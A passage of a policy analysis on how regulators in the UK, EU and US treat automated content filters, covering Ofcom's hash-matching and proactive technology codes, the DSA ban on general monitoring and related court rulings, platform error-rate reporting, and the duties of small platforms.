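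The weakest part of the estimate is the number of children protected per report. Ofcom attributed 40% of the cases to hash matching of public content, based on an industry expert's estimate of 30% to 50%. It then divided the number of children the British authorities protected by the number of usable reports they received. If half as many children were protected per report and the benefits were properly discounted, the highest cost estimate for the service with 700,000 users would exceed the benefit.

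Some of the children had also suffered harm before the police reached them, so the measure did not prevent all the damage Ofcom counted. But Ofcom did not assign a value to sparing victims the continued circulation of their images or sparing users from coming across them, benefits it expects to be substantial.

### Why Ofcom dropped the threshold for file-sharing sites

In November 2023 Ofcom proposed exempting file-sharing services with 70,000 users or fewer from hash matching. The final codes removed this threshold. Costs had not fallen in the meantime, though Ofcom corrected its cost estimates after learning that the £1,000 membership fee covered the matching software as well as the hash list.

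Two other findings mattered more. A key reason for the threshold had been Ofcom's fear that the organisations behind the hash databases could not cope with many new users, but consultation responses made it less concerned. Ofcom also concluded that many small file-sharing sites were at exceptionally high risk. Investigators had found far more abuse images on some of them than on the site Ofcom used for its estimate, and offenders could easily move to any site the threshold exempted.

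Several respondents warned Ofcom about the burden on small organisations. INVIVIA said integrating the technology could be "costly and technically demanding" for small platforms, and the Scottish Government asked Ofcom to consider whether community and voluntary groups could afford the measure. Ofcom accepted that the costs could take a larger share of a small provider's income, but noted that some charities help small services with cheap options. It decided that the likely benefit justified the cost for high-risk file-sharing services, including those with fewer than 70,000 users.

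Ofcom's figures can be used to estimate how many users a site needs before the measure's benefits exceed its costs. For a file-sharing site with the average amount of abuse material for its size, the threshold is about 7,600 monthly UK users at the low-cost estimates. It would fall only to about 6,600 if the software and hash lists were free, but would rise to nearly 140,000 at the high-cost estimates for labour. The time that engineers and lawyers take therefore matters far more to a small site than the price of the software and hash lists. For sites with only a few hundred users, Ofcom's decision relies on the site holding more abuse material than average, or on benefits that Ofcom did not put a value on.

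### Why the same sums are harder for a classifier

Ofcom's case for hash matching depends on its expectation that moderation costs will rise with the amount of known abuse material on a service, so a provider with little to find will have little to review. Most classifiers lack this feature. Match Group, which runs several dating apps, told Ofcom that hash matches on its services were negligible and that it staffed the work accordingly. False matches also cost money to check, but Ofcom expects providers to limit them by adjusting the software.

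When a classifier looks for new material, the cost of human review may depend mainly on how many innocent files people upload. Suppose a service has 700,000 users who each upload one picture a month, or 8.4 million pictures a year in total. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, moderators must review 84,000 innocent pictures. At one minute per picture and £20 an hour, that costs £28,000 a year, even if nobody uploads an illegal image. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it costs £2,800.

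Accuracy therefore directly affects whether the measure is proportionate. The innocent pictures may include a family photograph of a child in the bath, and a wrong decision about it could lead a service to report a parent to the police. Ofcom's model includes the wages of the moderator who checks the picture but no cost to the parent.

### The June 2025 proposal to look for suitable technology

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a much broader duty. *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025), a briefing by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, sets out the wording. A provider within scope would first assess whether any proactive technology could detect the illegal content in question, was technically feasible on its service and met a set of criteria. If so, the provider should deploy it. Providers already using such tools should test them against the same criteria and improve them if necessary. The target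 harms included fraud, grooming, illegal suicide content and new child abuse images.

Of all Ofcom's proposals, the June 2025 one came closest to the argument from cheap filters. Under it, a provider that found no suitable tool one year might find one the next, and would then have to use it. A tool such as a small language model that applies a written rule about investment scams could have triggered this duty. The hash-matching measures, by contrast, name a technology, so a provider's duty stays the same until Ofcom amends the code.

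The proposals would mostly have exempted the smallest firms. According to Open Rights Group's summary, they covered large services at medium or high risk of a relevant harm, and high-risk services with more than 700,000 users. Smaller services were covered only if they were file-sharing sites at high risk of child abuse images, or had identified a high risk of grooming. A low-risk village forum would have stayed out of scope even if filters were cheap.

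The same consultation proposed hash matching for terrorist material and for intimate images shared without consent. Open Rights Group objected that nobody checks the pictures behind the main database of intimate images before services match against it. Someone could register the hash of a politician's campaign photograph and have services remove the photograph.

### The intimate-image measure of May 2026

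Ofcom confirmed the intimate-image measure on 18 May 2026, before the others. It argued that such abuse was widespread and apparently increasing, that generative AI was adding to it, and that services already using hash matching had shown that it works. Ofcom wants providers to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, where people can register hashes of their own intimate pictures. The measure took effect on 30 September, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom strengthens rules on non-consensual intimate images*.

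Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) distinguishes hashes of images that someone has confirmed to be intimate image abuse from unconfirmed hashes. The first time a post matches an unconfirmed hash, the provider should treat the match only as a reason for suspicion and review the post. If the picture is harmless, the provider should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from the database. After that first review, or if the hash was already confirmed, the provider may take matching posts down automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology.

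Providers should normally use perceptual matching, and they must set it to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Ofcom gives no figure for either. It lists what the provider should take into account:

- how much intimate image abuse is likely to be on the service;
- what proportion of the flagged content is a false positive;
- how well the provider's other checks catch those false positives.

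The provider should record how it struck the balance and review the technology's performance at least every six months. Human reviewers should check "an appropriate proportion" of what the software flags. The right proportion depends on how reliable the technology has proved, how serious the abuse could be, and how a wrong decision would affect the person who posted the picture.

The provider still pays for human review, but the amount of review depends on how accurate its matches are. A service that can show its matches are nearly always right may need to check only a small sample.

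### What Ofcom decided in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom published its decisions on the remaining proposals. It extended hash matching for child abuse images to more services, including pornographic ones, and recommended hash matching for terrorist content. It also made a recommendation on previously unidentified child abuse images, its first to go beyond lists of known material.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that this last measure applies to large platforms and covers only what users share publicly. For encrypted chats, a platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms backed by a police report. Ofcom concluded that it has no power to make companies scan people's phones.

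Ofcom did not extend the measure to other harms. It dropped the plan to have platforms detect fraud automatically because, Martin reports, it had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools for detecting child abuse images. The delay therefore came from a lack of evidence that fraud filters work well enough to recommend, not from their price. Availability doesn't seem to have been the obstacle either, since many companies sell fraud filters and anyone can write a prompt about scams.

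Under the new rules, Ofcom exempts a provider if the technology would "materially compromise the security" of its service, but high costs or the need to redesign the service would not be sufficient defences on their own, as Martin reports. A price cut doesn't change the duty of a large platform that already has to pay for an expensive tool to find child abuse images, and it doesn't create a duty to use a fraud filter if Ofcom doubts that the filter works.

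Ofcom has thus extended the duty to new material for the harm where policy-as-prompt helps least, because an ordinary firm can't lawfully test its own filter for that harm. It has postponed the duty for fraud and encouragement of suicide, which often appear as text that a small language model can process at low cost. Ofcom's caution is consistent with the error rates described earlier. Whether an investment offer is a fraud may also depend on facts outside the post.

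Ofcom will return to these harms in spring 2027, when it says it will consult on recommending proactive technology for "a broader range of harms". Better accuracy figures for language models could then matter more than another price cut, particularly if they come from tests on real posts.

The November measures are still drafts. On 16 November, the government laid before Parliament amendments to four existing codes and a new code for technology that detects unknown content (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice*, 2026). Either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later, according to Murray. As of early December 2026, the 40 days are still running. Martin expects the rules to apply from February 2027 if Parliament does not object.

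### Whether an open-ended duty is "prescribed by law"

If Ofcom revives the June 2025 approach for other harms, it will face a legal objection that has little to do with cost. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict freedom of expression only in ways "prescribed by law". The European Court of Human Rights has long interpreted this to require rules precise enough for people to foresee, to a reasonable degree, how the rules will affect them.

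Graham Smith, a British internet lawyer, argues in *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (Society for Computers and Law, 2025) that open-ended filtering duties are too vague to pass this test. He also describes Ofcom's measures as a further step away from EU law, because the DSA forbids the general monitoring obligations that the British Act's preventative duties envisage.

If Ofcom says only that the balance should be appropriate, two forums like the one in the earlier examples could in good faith choose false alarm rates of 0.1% and 2%. The second forum would flag about twenty times as many innocent posts as the first. A user who reads the code can't tell how likely software is to remove a lawful post. The provider is uncertain too, because following the code protects it only if it can tell whether it has done so.

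Ofcom replies that the measures are principles-based. Because services differ in their users, risks and technology, it sets criteria and lets each provider decide how to meet them. A single precision requirement could be too strict for finding threats to children and too lax for finding spam, and it could soon be out of date. Ofcom instead relies on procedure to protect users. The intimate-image measure lists the written record, the six-monthly reviews, the human checks and the right to complain as safeguards for freedom of expression and privacy.

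These safeguards make it easier for Ofcom to find out what a provider did and challenge it afterwards. They do less to make the result foreseeable, since a provider can carefully document its false alarm rate even when that rate is high. This unpredictability matters more with classifiers than with hash matching. Hash matching can remove only pictures that resemble a listed one, so even a loosely worded duty has limited effects on speech. A classifier can flag anything that anyone writes, so the amount of lawful speech removed depends on its settings.

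The Act is stricter about private messages. Section 121 lets Ofcom order a company to look for child abuse material in them, but only with technology accredited against the government's accuracy standards. Those standards came into force in September 2026, but Martin notes that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool by mid-November. A similar minimum standard for filters on public posts would answer much of Smith's objection. Small firms could also use it to check whether the cheap filter they are considering is good enough to comply.

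## What the Digital Services Act requires and what the ban on general monitoring blocks

In the UK, Ofcom can recommend that services search public posts for illegal material, and it can widen that recommendation when better tools appear. Article 8 of the DSA stops EU and national authorities from imposing a general duty to run such searches, even if the searches would cost little. Cheaper filters therefore matter in the EU mainly under the articles that govern what a service does after it receives a complaint, removes a post or grows very large.

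| Article | Who it applies to | What it provides | What a cheap filter changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All intermediaries | Voluntary searches alone do not end a provider's protection from liability | Nothing in the rule, but more providers can afford to search |
| 8 | All intermediaries | No general duty to monitor | Nothing |
| 15 | All except micro and small firms | Yearly reports, including error rates of automated tools | Adds work for a firm that starts filtering |
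| 16 | Hosts | Prompt and careful decisions on notices | Lowers the cost |
| 17 | Hosts | Reasons for each restriction | Lowers the cost of each explanation, but more removals need more explanations |
| 20 | Online platforms, except micro and small firms | Complaints handled under qualified staff | Little for each complaint, but more removals bring more complaints |
| 28 | Platforms open to minors, with the same exception | Appropriate and proportionate protection | Can raise the duty |
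| 34–35 | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Can raise the duty |

### Three rulings on the limits of a search

The preamble to the DSA, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), excludes general monitoring duties, whether "de jure" or "de facto", but still allows authorities to order monitoring "in a specific case". The Court of Justice has had to decide how broad a specific search can be before it becomes general monitoring.

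In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court rejected an order that would have made a Belgian internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated works, partly because the provider would have had to pay for a complicated, costly and permanent system. Cheaper software addresses that objection about cost, but not the Court's other objections that the system would examine every customer's communications and might block lawful ones.

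The main test comes from *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019). A Facebook user had insulted the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek in a post that Austrian courts found defamatory. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove identical posts, whoever wrote them. The order may also cover "equivalent" posts, which convey essentially the same message in slightly different words. But the order must specify what to look for and must not require the host to assess differences in wording independently.

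Suppose a court finds that a named mayor did not take a bribe from a builder, and orders a host to remove the claim that the mayor did. The host can search for "the mayor took the builder's bribe" and close variants. If a user writes that the mayor took money from a different firm, someone has to decide whether this new claim is true, so the order can't cover it. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, observes that the ruling implies the use of automated tools and perhaps some monitoring, and that it is still unclear how to reconcile this with fundamental rights.

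*Poland v Parliament* (2022) upheld the Copyright Directive's filtering duty but applied the same limit to copyright filters. The Court said that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. Services also can't be required to block an upload if they would need an independent assessment to find it unlawful. The Court gave no figure for "adequately". The filter in the earlier forum example would be hard to defend if it deleted posts automatically, because 82% of the posts it flagged were innocent.

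In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union required a classified advertising site to check advertisements before publishing them. The Court's *Monthly case law digest* (2026) explains why the ban on general monitoring, then in the E-Commerce Directive, did not prevent this. The directive does not apply to questions of data protection, so the ban could not limit the site's duties under the GDPR. The Court added that those duties could not "in any event" count as general monitoring.

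Keller finds the second point odd, because the Court had just put the directive's rules aside. She argues that if the site must review every advertisement, that is general monitoring under older case law such as *L'Oréal v eBay*. The site must also judge whether new uploads are legal, which is the independent assessment that *Glawischnig-Piesczek* ruled out. She expects claimants to argue that the Court has redefined general monitoring and that similar duties are now possible under the DSA.

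The Court did limit the duty to advertisements containing sensitive data, on a site whose operator knows or ought to know that such advertisements are likely to appear. But the operator has to check every advertisement to find them. At the prices given earlier, GPT-6 Luna could read 100,000 advertisements a month, at 1,000 tokens each, for about $10. If it wrongly flagged 2% of them as containing sensitive data, about 2,000 advertisers a month would have to prove their identity for no reason, and the site would have to process their documents.

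The law firm Reed Smith thinks the ruling may in effect require platforms to screen content before publication. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) concludes that platforms can no longer be sure they are protected from liability in data protection cases, even if they remove posts promptly when notified. Keller thinks the largest platforms can adapt systems they already run, while many smaller rivals can't.

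### Whether a filter that reads in context changes the test

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* the Court said the host would not have to make an independent assessment because it had "recourse to automated search tools and technologies". At the time, such tools mostly matched words and images. A language model can apply the court's order as a written rule and recognise that "he pocketed the builder's money" repeats the claim about the mayor. It can also leave up a newspaper report of the judgment, which a word match might delete.

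Cheaper and better filters arguably widen the searches a court may order. The court has already ruled that a claim is unlawful, and the software only looks for posts that make the same claim in other words. The host's staff assess nothing, and better tools find more of these equivalent posts. Lower prices also make it harder for a small host to object that such an order is too expensive.

The opposing argument is that the test concerns the decision itself, regardless of whether a person or a program makes it. The host chooses the model, adapts the prompt and sets the threshold, so the result is the host's own assessment. Applying the rule also involves judgement, because two good filters can classify the same sentence differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which were equally accurate in one of the tests described earlier, gave different answers on whether a sentence about punching Nazis was a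 threat.

False alarms also create a need for human review. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a month and 20 of them repeat the claim about the mayor. A filter with 90% recall and a false alarm rate of only 0.01% would find 18 of the 20 and flag about 1,000 others. The host must then either assess the flagged posts individually or delete many lawful ones.

The case law better supports the view that automating a decision is not enough to satisfy the test. In *Poland v Parliament*, the Court accepted that some services could comply only by using automated filters, but it held that they could not be required to block uploads that would need an independent assessment. A language model could still have a narrower use in extending orders against specific posts to equivalent ones. If a court lists the elements that make a post equivalent, the model only has to recognise paraphrases, and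 even a small host could afford to run it.

### Voluntary searches under Article 7

Most filtering in the EU is voluntary, in that no authority has ordered it. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms. This figure makes removals of illegal content look somewhat rarer than they were. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that when a post breaks both the law and the platform's terms, LinkedIn and Pinterest count it only as a breach of terms.

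Article 7 makes it safer for a host to buy a filter, but the filter may alert the host to illegal posts, and the host is then liable if it fails to act quickly. Keller warns that this risk encourages cautious hosts to remove anything that might be illegal. If a moderator clears a flagged post and a court later finds it unlawful, the host may be worse off than if nobody had reviewed it.

To keep the protection, providers must also search "in good faith and in a diligent manner". According to the preamble, they should, for example, take reasonable measures to ensure that their automated tools are reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible. This is the closest the DSA comes to a technological standard for filters, and it applies only to providers that choose to filter.

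As accurate models become cheaper, a host may find it harder to defend using an inaccurate one. A host that let Shieldstral delete everything it flagged would struggle to show that it had acted diligently, because general-purpose models raised far fewer false alarms in the tests described earlier. A recital creates no duty of its own, but a court could use this one to interpret the article.

### Notices, reasons and complaints

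Under Article 16, anyone can notify a host of content they consider illegal. The host then counts as knowing about the content if a diligent provider could see that it was illegal "without a detailed legal examination". A cheap filter can group duplicate notices and put threats to life at the top of the queue. Under the preamble, hosts are already expected to act faster on such threats, so a host that could easily have sorted its notices may find a long delay harder to excuse. A host that uses automation to process notices or decide on them must tell the person who sent the notice.

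Notices account for a small part of moderation on the largest services. In the second half of 2025, Facebook reported taking about 155,000 actions after ordinary notices and 172 million on its own initiative under its terms, about 1,100 times as many. Savings on handling Article 16 notices will therefore matter less to such a platform than the cost of explaining and defending its own decisions.

Article 17 requires a host to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes a post, reduces its visibility, or suspends the user's account. The statement must cite the law or contract term, explain why the post breaks it, and disclose any use of automation. Hosts don't have to explain the removal of deceptive bulk advertising, so they need to send few statements for posts that spam filters remove.

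CoPE outputs only a 1 or 0, with no explanation. A reasoning model could draft one for each of the 4,880 posts that the forum's filter flags each month. At 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per post, OpenAI's smaller safety model would do this for less than $1 a month. But if CoPE removed a post and another model wrote the explanation, the user might receive a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

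Article 20 lets users complain free of charge for at least six months and requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means". Suppose the forum belongs to a firm too large for the small-firm exemption and deletes every flagged post automatically. If a tenth of the 3,980 users whose innocent posts it deletes each month complain, and each complaint takes five minutes to handle, staff need 33 hours a month.

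Checking all 4,880 flagged posts before deleting them would take 81 hours. Waiting for complaints instead saves the firm 48 hours but leaves nine-tenths of the innocent posts deleted. Enarsson's related criticism is that the DSA as a whole shifts part of the responsibility to users, who have to ask for a human to review an automated decision.

Users who complain often succeed. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users challenged through internal complaint systems. In the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that independent dispute bodies closed in the first half of 2025, they overturned the platform's decision 52% of the time. These figures are not error rates for all moderation, because people are more likely to challenge decisions they think are wrong.

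These safeguards may not cover removals on data protection grounds. Keller points out that courts and data protection authorities have generally interpreted the GDPR as forbidding search engines from telling publishers that their pages have been delisted. If the same interpretation applied to social media after *Russmedia*, a user might not learn that a platform had removed their post, and so could not challenge the decision.

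### What platforms report about their filters' errors

Article 15 requires yearly reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A firm above the small-firm limit that buys its first filter therefore has to measure how accurate it is, which can cost far more than running the filter, as the forum example showed.

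Wei, Zufall and Jia argue in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that the law permits deficient reporting because it does not specify the test data or who decides the correct answers. They add that plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is unsuitable when violations are rare.

New templates have made platforms' transparency reports easier to compare. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes the first reports to use them, which platforms published early that year with common categories and in a machine-readable format. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures that the eight largest social media services reported for the second half of 2025.

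Those figures make it possible to estimate what kind of material each service tested, because accuracy, precision and recall together imply the share of tested items that broke the rules:

**share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]**

The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
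|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible share |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
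| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

YouTube's figures for users' content are consistent with a test on ordinary uploads, and TikTok's are consistent with a test on material it already suspected. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one test, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 0.88. The services may instead have averaged the results of several tests. Either way, the figures don't show whether TikTok's filter is better than YouTube's, and a small firm can't use them as a standard for judging its own.

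The largest services must also break their figures down by official EU language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead. A regulator therefore can't easily tell whether a filter that works in English also works in Estonian.

### What the transparency database can show

Online platforms above the small-firm limit must also send the Commission the reasons they give users for moderation decisions under Article 17. In early September 2026, the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion of these statements from the previous 180 days, or 21 million a day, from 367 active platforms. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

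That percentage is weak evidence about social media. Maynard reports in a blog post about the database that Google Shopping supplies a large majority of the entries, nearly all of them for product listings it removed. The overall share could therefore change because Google Shopping changed its procedures, even if every social network moderated as before.

Platforms also record automation differently. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 and found that Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated, although both reported extensive automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, even though it made them almost instantly. TikTok marked most of its decisions as fully automated.

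The number of decisions is uncertain too. YouTube reported that it had acted on its own initiative against users' content about 30 million times under its terms, but the database contained only 170,000 such actions. X submitted almost no statements during the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay in sending them was 31 days.

The database is still useful for studying how platforms apply their rules. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of its records, found that platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. Manual moderation tended to be slower than automated moderation and more often specific to a territory. Territorial differences matter for illegal speech because a post may be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

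But the records contain only posts that a platform restricted, so they can't show how many harmful posts a filter missed or what share of innocent posts it flagged. They also don't distinguish posts caught by a language model from posts caught by a keyword list. Small firms don't have to submit statements, so the database wouldn't show it if thousands of small forums began using cheap custom filters.

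Appeals offer some evidence of whether filtering is excessive. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a sharp rise in Meta's enforcement actions, during which the total number of appeals stayed roughly level. Appeals might have risen if Meta had begun removing more legitimate posts, but this is weak evidence that it had not, because users may not notice a removal or may not bother to appeal.

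### Minors, very large services and the 2026 designations

The argument from cheap filters is stronger under Article 28, which requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors. Suppose a medium-sized gaming site knows that adults are approaching children in its public chat. If a filter could find many of those approaches cheaply and with few false alarms, the site would find it harder to justify doing nothing. But the site could instead make children's accounts private and block messages from strangers, which might cost even less and would involve no monitoring.

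Articles 34 and 35 similarly require the largest services to assess systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The listed measures include changes to content moderation. Enarsson concludes that EU law in effect requires these platforms to use advanced moderation that combines automation with human oversight, although this requirement is rarely explicit.

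The Commission can criticise a large platform's safeguards as ineffective, but the ban on general monitoring limits the remedies it can demand. The price of filters will seldom decide such a case, since these companies already run them. Cheaper filters could matter more for gaps in coverage. A platform that moderates well in English but poorly in a smaller language would find it harder to excuse that gap if an accurate filter for the language were readily available.

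On 31 August 2026 the Commission extended these duties to three more services, bringing the total to 28. It designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026), and Slaughter and May report 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox. The companies have until the end of December to comply. Their duties grew because of their user numbers, regardless of any change in the price of filters.

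The three face different moderation problems. Reddit relies on volunteer moderators to enforce each community's rules. Custom filters seem well suited to this task, although Jev and Laya often misidentified such rules in the tests described earlier. Roblox has many young users, who can create games and interact with each other. OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's risks every year and before adding features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Since OpenAI also publishes a filter that applies any written policy, it could hardly argue that such technology was unavailable.

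ChatGPT's classification may determine which other articles apply to it. Slaughter and May report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", the term it also used for WhatsApp when it designated the app's public Channels feature in January 2026. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that search engines are a form of hosting because they store what users enter, and that ChatGPT also resembles a platform because users can publish customised versions of it. If courts accept the hosting argument, OpenAI would have to handle notices of illegal content under Article 16 and give users reasons for content restrictions under Article 17, as well as manage systemic risks.

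The Commission has come closest to using available technology as a benchmark in its July 2025 guidelines on Article 28. They present an EU age-verification app as a reference standard for age checks, but the app does not assess what people post. Recent enforcement has not set a benchmark for filters either. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok's binding commitments of December 2025 concern its archive of advertisements. TikTok must show each advertisement in full and update the archive within 24 hours. The Commission's investigation into how TikTok protects minors remained open.

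## What regulators expect of small platforms and small users of AI

The software for a custom filter now costs a small forum about $20 a month, so a small firm may seem to have no excuse for going without one. That conclusion holds for a particular firm only if four things are true:

1. It can afford the filter once it has also paid for integration and staff time.
2. The filter works on what the firm's own users post.
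3. The firm has someone who can run the filter and check its mistakes.
4. The filter does the users more good than harm.

Lawmakers have rarely asked these questions directly. Instead they have exempted firms by size, singled them out by risk, or applied one rule to everybody.

### How many services are small, and what the law costs them

In an October 2024 impact assessment, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that the Online Safety Act covers 25,100 UK organisations, about 80% of which have fewer than ten staff. The department based this on a sample of 500 firms from the official business register, then adjusted for civil society groups and types of platform that the sample had missed. The estimate is rough, and the department also tested totals from 19,400 to 139,000. The real share of very small services may be higher, because a forum that one person runs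 as a hobby would probably not appear on a business register.

The total would have been about 180,000 if the government had not exempted services with little user interaction, such as shops that only host product reviews. That exemption, which depends on what a service does, freed far more small firms than any size threshold in the Act.

The table gives the department's cost estimates per firm, in 2019 prices. The high-risk column covers firms that must start assessing their risks and also do more moderation.

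| Size of firm | Number in scope | One-off cost at medium risk | Usual yearly cost | Yearly cost at high risk | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 staff) | 20,300 | £3,740 | £87 | £8,500 | 5.3% |
| Small (10–49) | 1,220 | £7,250 | £87 | £50,800 | 0.7% |
| Medium (50–249) | 2,910 | £7,040 | £300 | £321,000 | 28.0% |
| Large | 680 | £18,400 | £599 | £4,240,000 | 65.9% |

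The usual yearly cost is so low because the department assumes that 97.5% of firms already assess their risks. That seems optimistic for a company of three people. A low-risk micro firm that has never done an assessment would pay £6,040 a year, nearly all of it for the assessment.

The difference between that figure and the £8,500 for a high-risk micro firm implies about £2,500 a year for extra moderation. Checking the flagged posts in the earlier forum example would cost £14,640, several times as much. In its sensitivity tests, the department expresses moderation costs as a share of turnover, based on interviews with firms, so its estimates don't depend on the price of any tool.

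The department placed only about 120 of the 21,500 micro and small firms in its high-risk group. It probably missed some dangerous small sites, because its scoring system gave points for wide reach.

### What small firms escape under the DSA

The DSA exempts micro and small enterprises from many of its duties. These are firms with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. They must still deal with illegal content once someone reports it, as Bradley (2025) stresses in *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms*, a brief for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism.

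| Duty | Articles | Does it bind a micro or small firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to authorities' orders, name contact points, publish clear terms | 9–14 | Yes |
| Publish a yearly moderation report | 15 | No |
| Handle notices, give reasons for restrictions, report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | 16–18 | Yes, if it is a host |
| Run a complaints system, take part in out-of-court disputes, give priority to trusted flaggers, suspend repeat offenders | 20–23 | No |
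| Follow rules on further reporting, interface design, advertising and recommendations | 24–27 | No, but it must give an authority its user numbers on request |
| Protect minors | 28 | No |
| Check traders on a marketplace | 30–32 | No |

A firm that outgrows the size limit keeps most of these exemptions for another 12 months, but any firm loses them if the Commission designates its service as very large, however few staff it has.

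Small firms are exempt from Article 28, on protecting minors, where the argument from cheap filters was strongest outside the rules for the largest services. If a small host installs a filter anyway, Article 17 still requires it to give users reasons for each removal, so the filter adds to the host's legal work. The host doesn't have to set up a complaints system.

The EU's regulation on terrorist content has no exemption for small hosts. As Bradley explains, an authority can declare a host "exposed" to such content after at least two removal orders in 12 months. The host must then take measures against the content, though these may reflect the host's size and resources. The authority cannot require automated tools, so the host can decide whether to use a cheap filter.

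### How the UK reaches small services

British ministers normally exempt small firms from new regulation. The government decided not to exempt them here because offenders use small services, a firm's headcount is a poor guide to its reach, and users can move quickly from a large site to a small one. According to the impact assessment, 87% of the content that the Internet Watch Foundation gets removed comes from small and medium-sized sites.

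Every service in scope therefore has to assess its risks, let users report content and take down illegal material. For the smallest and safest services, a contact email address may be enough for reporting. Ofcom recommends much more for some small high-risk services, such as hash matching on file-sharing sites of any size. In mid-2024 it created a taskforce for small high-risk services. Bradley reports that Ofcom defines a service as "small but risky" if its monthly users number no more than about 1% of the UK population and it has high-risk features or other warning signs.

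Small firms told the government that they feared being forced to use technology they could not afford. The government replied that it would mandate specific technologies only in very limited circumstances, such as removing terrorist or child abuse content. Even then, it would do so only if no other action would be effective and the regulator was confident that the tools were highly accurate, so a low price alone would not justify a mandate.

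Smith (2026) argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that rules designed for algorithmic social media are unlikely to suit what may be the vast majority of services under the Act, including volunteer-led forums. He also notes that the Act requires Ofcom's recommended measures to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve in practice. Volunteers without a lawyer need that clarity more than large platforms do.

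### A 48-hour deadline for American platforms of every size

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies to platforms of any size. It covers any public website or app that primarily provides a forum for users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It exempts internet access providers, email, and sites that mainly publish their own material and have an incidental comment section. Congress also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these rules, authority over non-profit organisations, so a charity's discussion forum has the same deadline as Facebook.

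Since 19 May 2026, a platform has had 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image, real or computer-generated, published without the consent of the person shown. It must also make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies" within the same 48 hours.

The price of software affects only the search for copies, because what counts as a reasonable effort can depend on cost. Free hash-matching software can find copies of a reported picture, so a small platform would struggle to justify not searching for them. A filter that recognises nudity in new pictures doesn't add to this duty, because the Act does not require platforms to search for images that nobody has reported. The deadline also stays the same, as with the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content, so a one-person forum must still find someone to read requests while its owner is on holiday.

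In its guidance for businesses, the FTC uses firmer language than the Act and tells platforms they must find and remove the copies within 48 hours. It suggests hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, but doesn't require it. Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, but a platform breaks the rules only if it fails to "reasonably comply", which may protect a small operator who makes an honest mistake. Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reports that the FTC has opened a website for complaints and sent warning letters.

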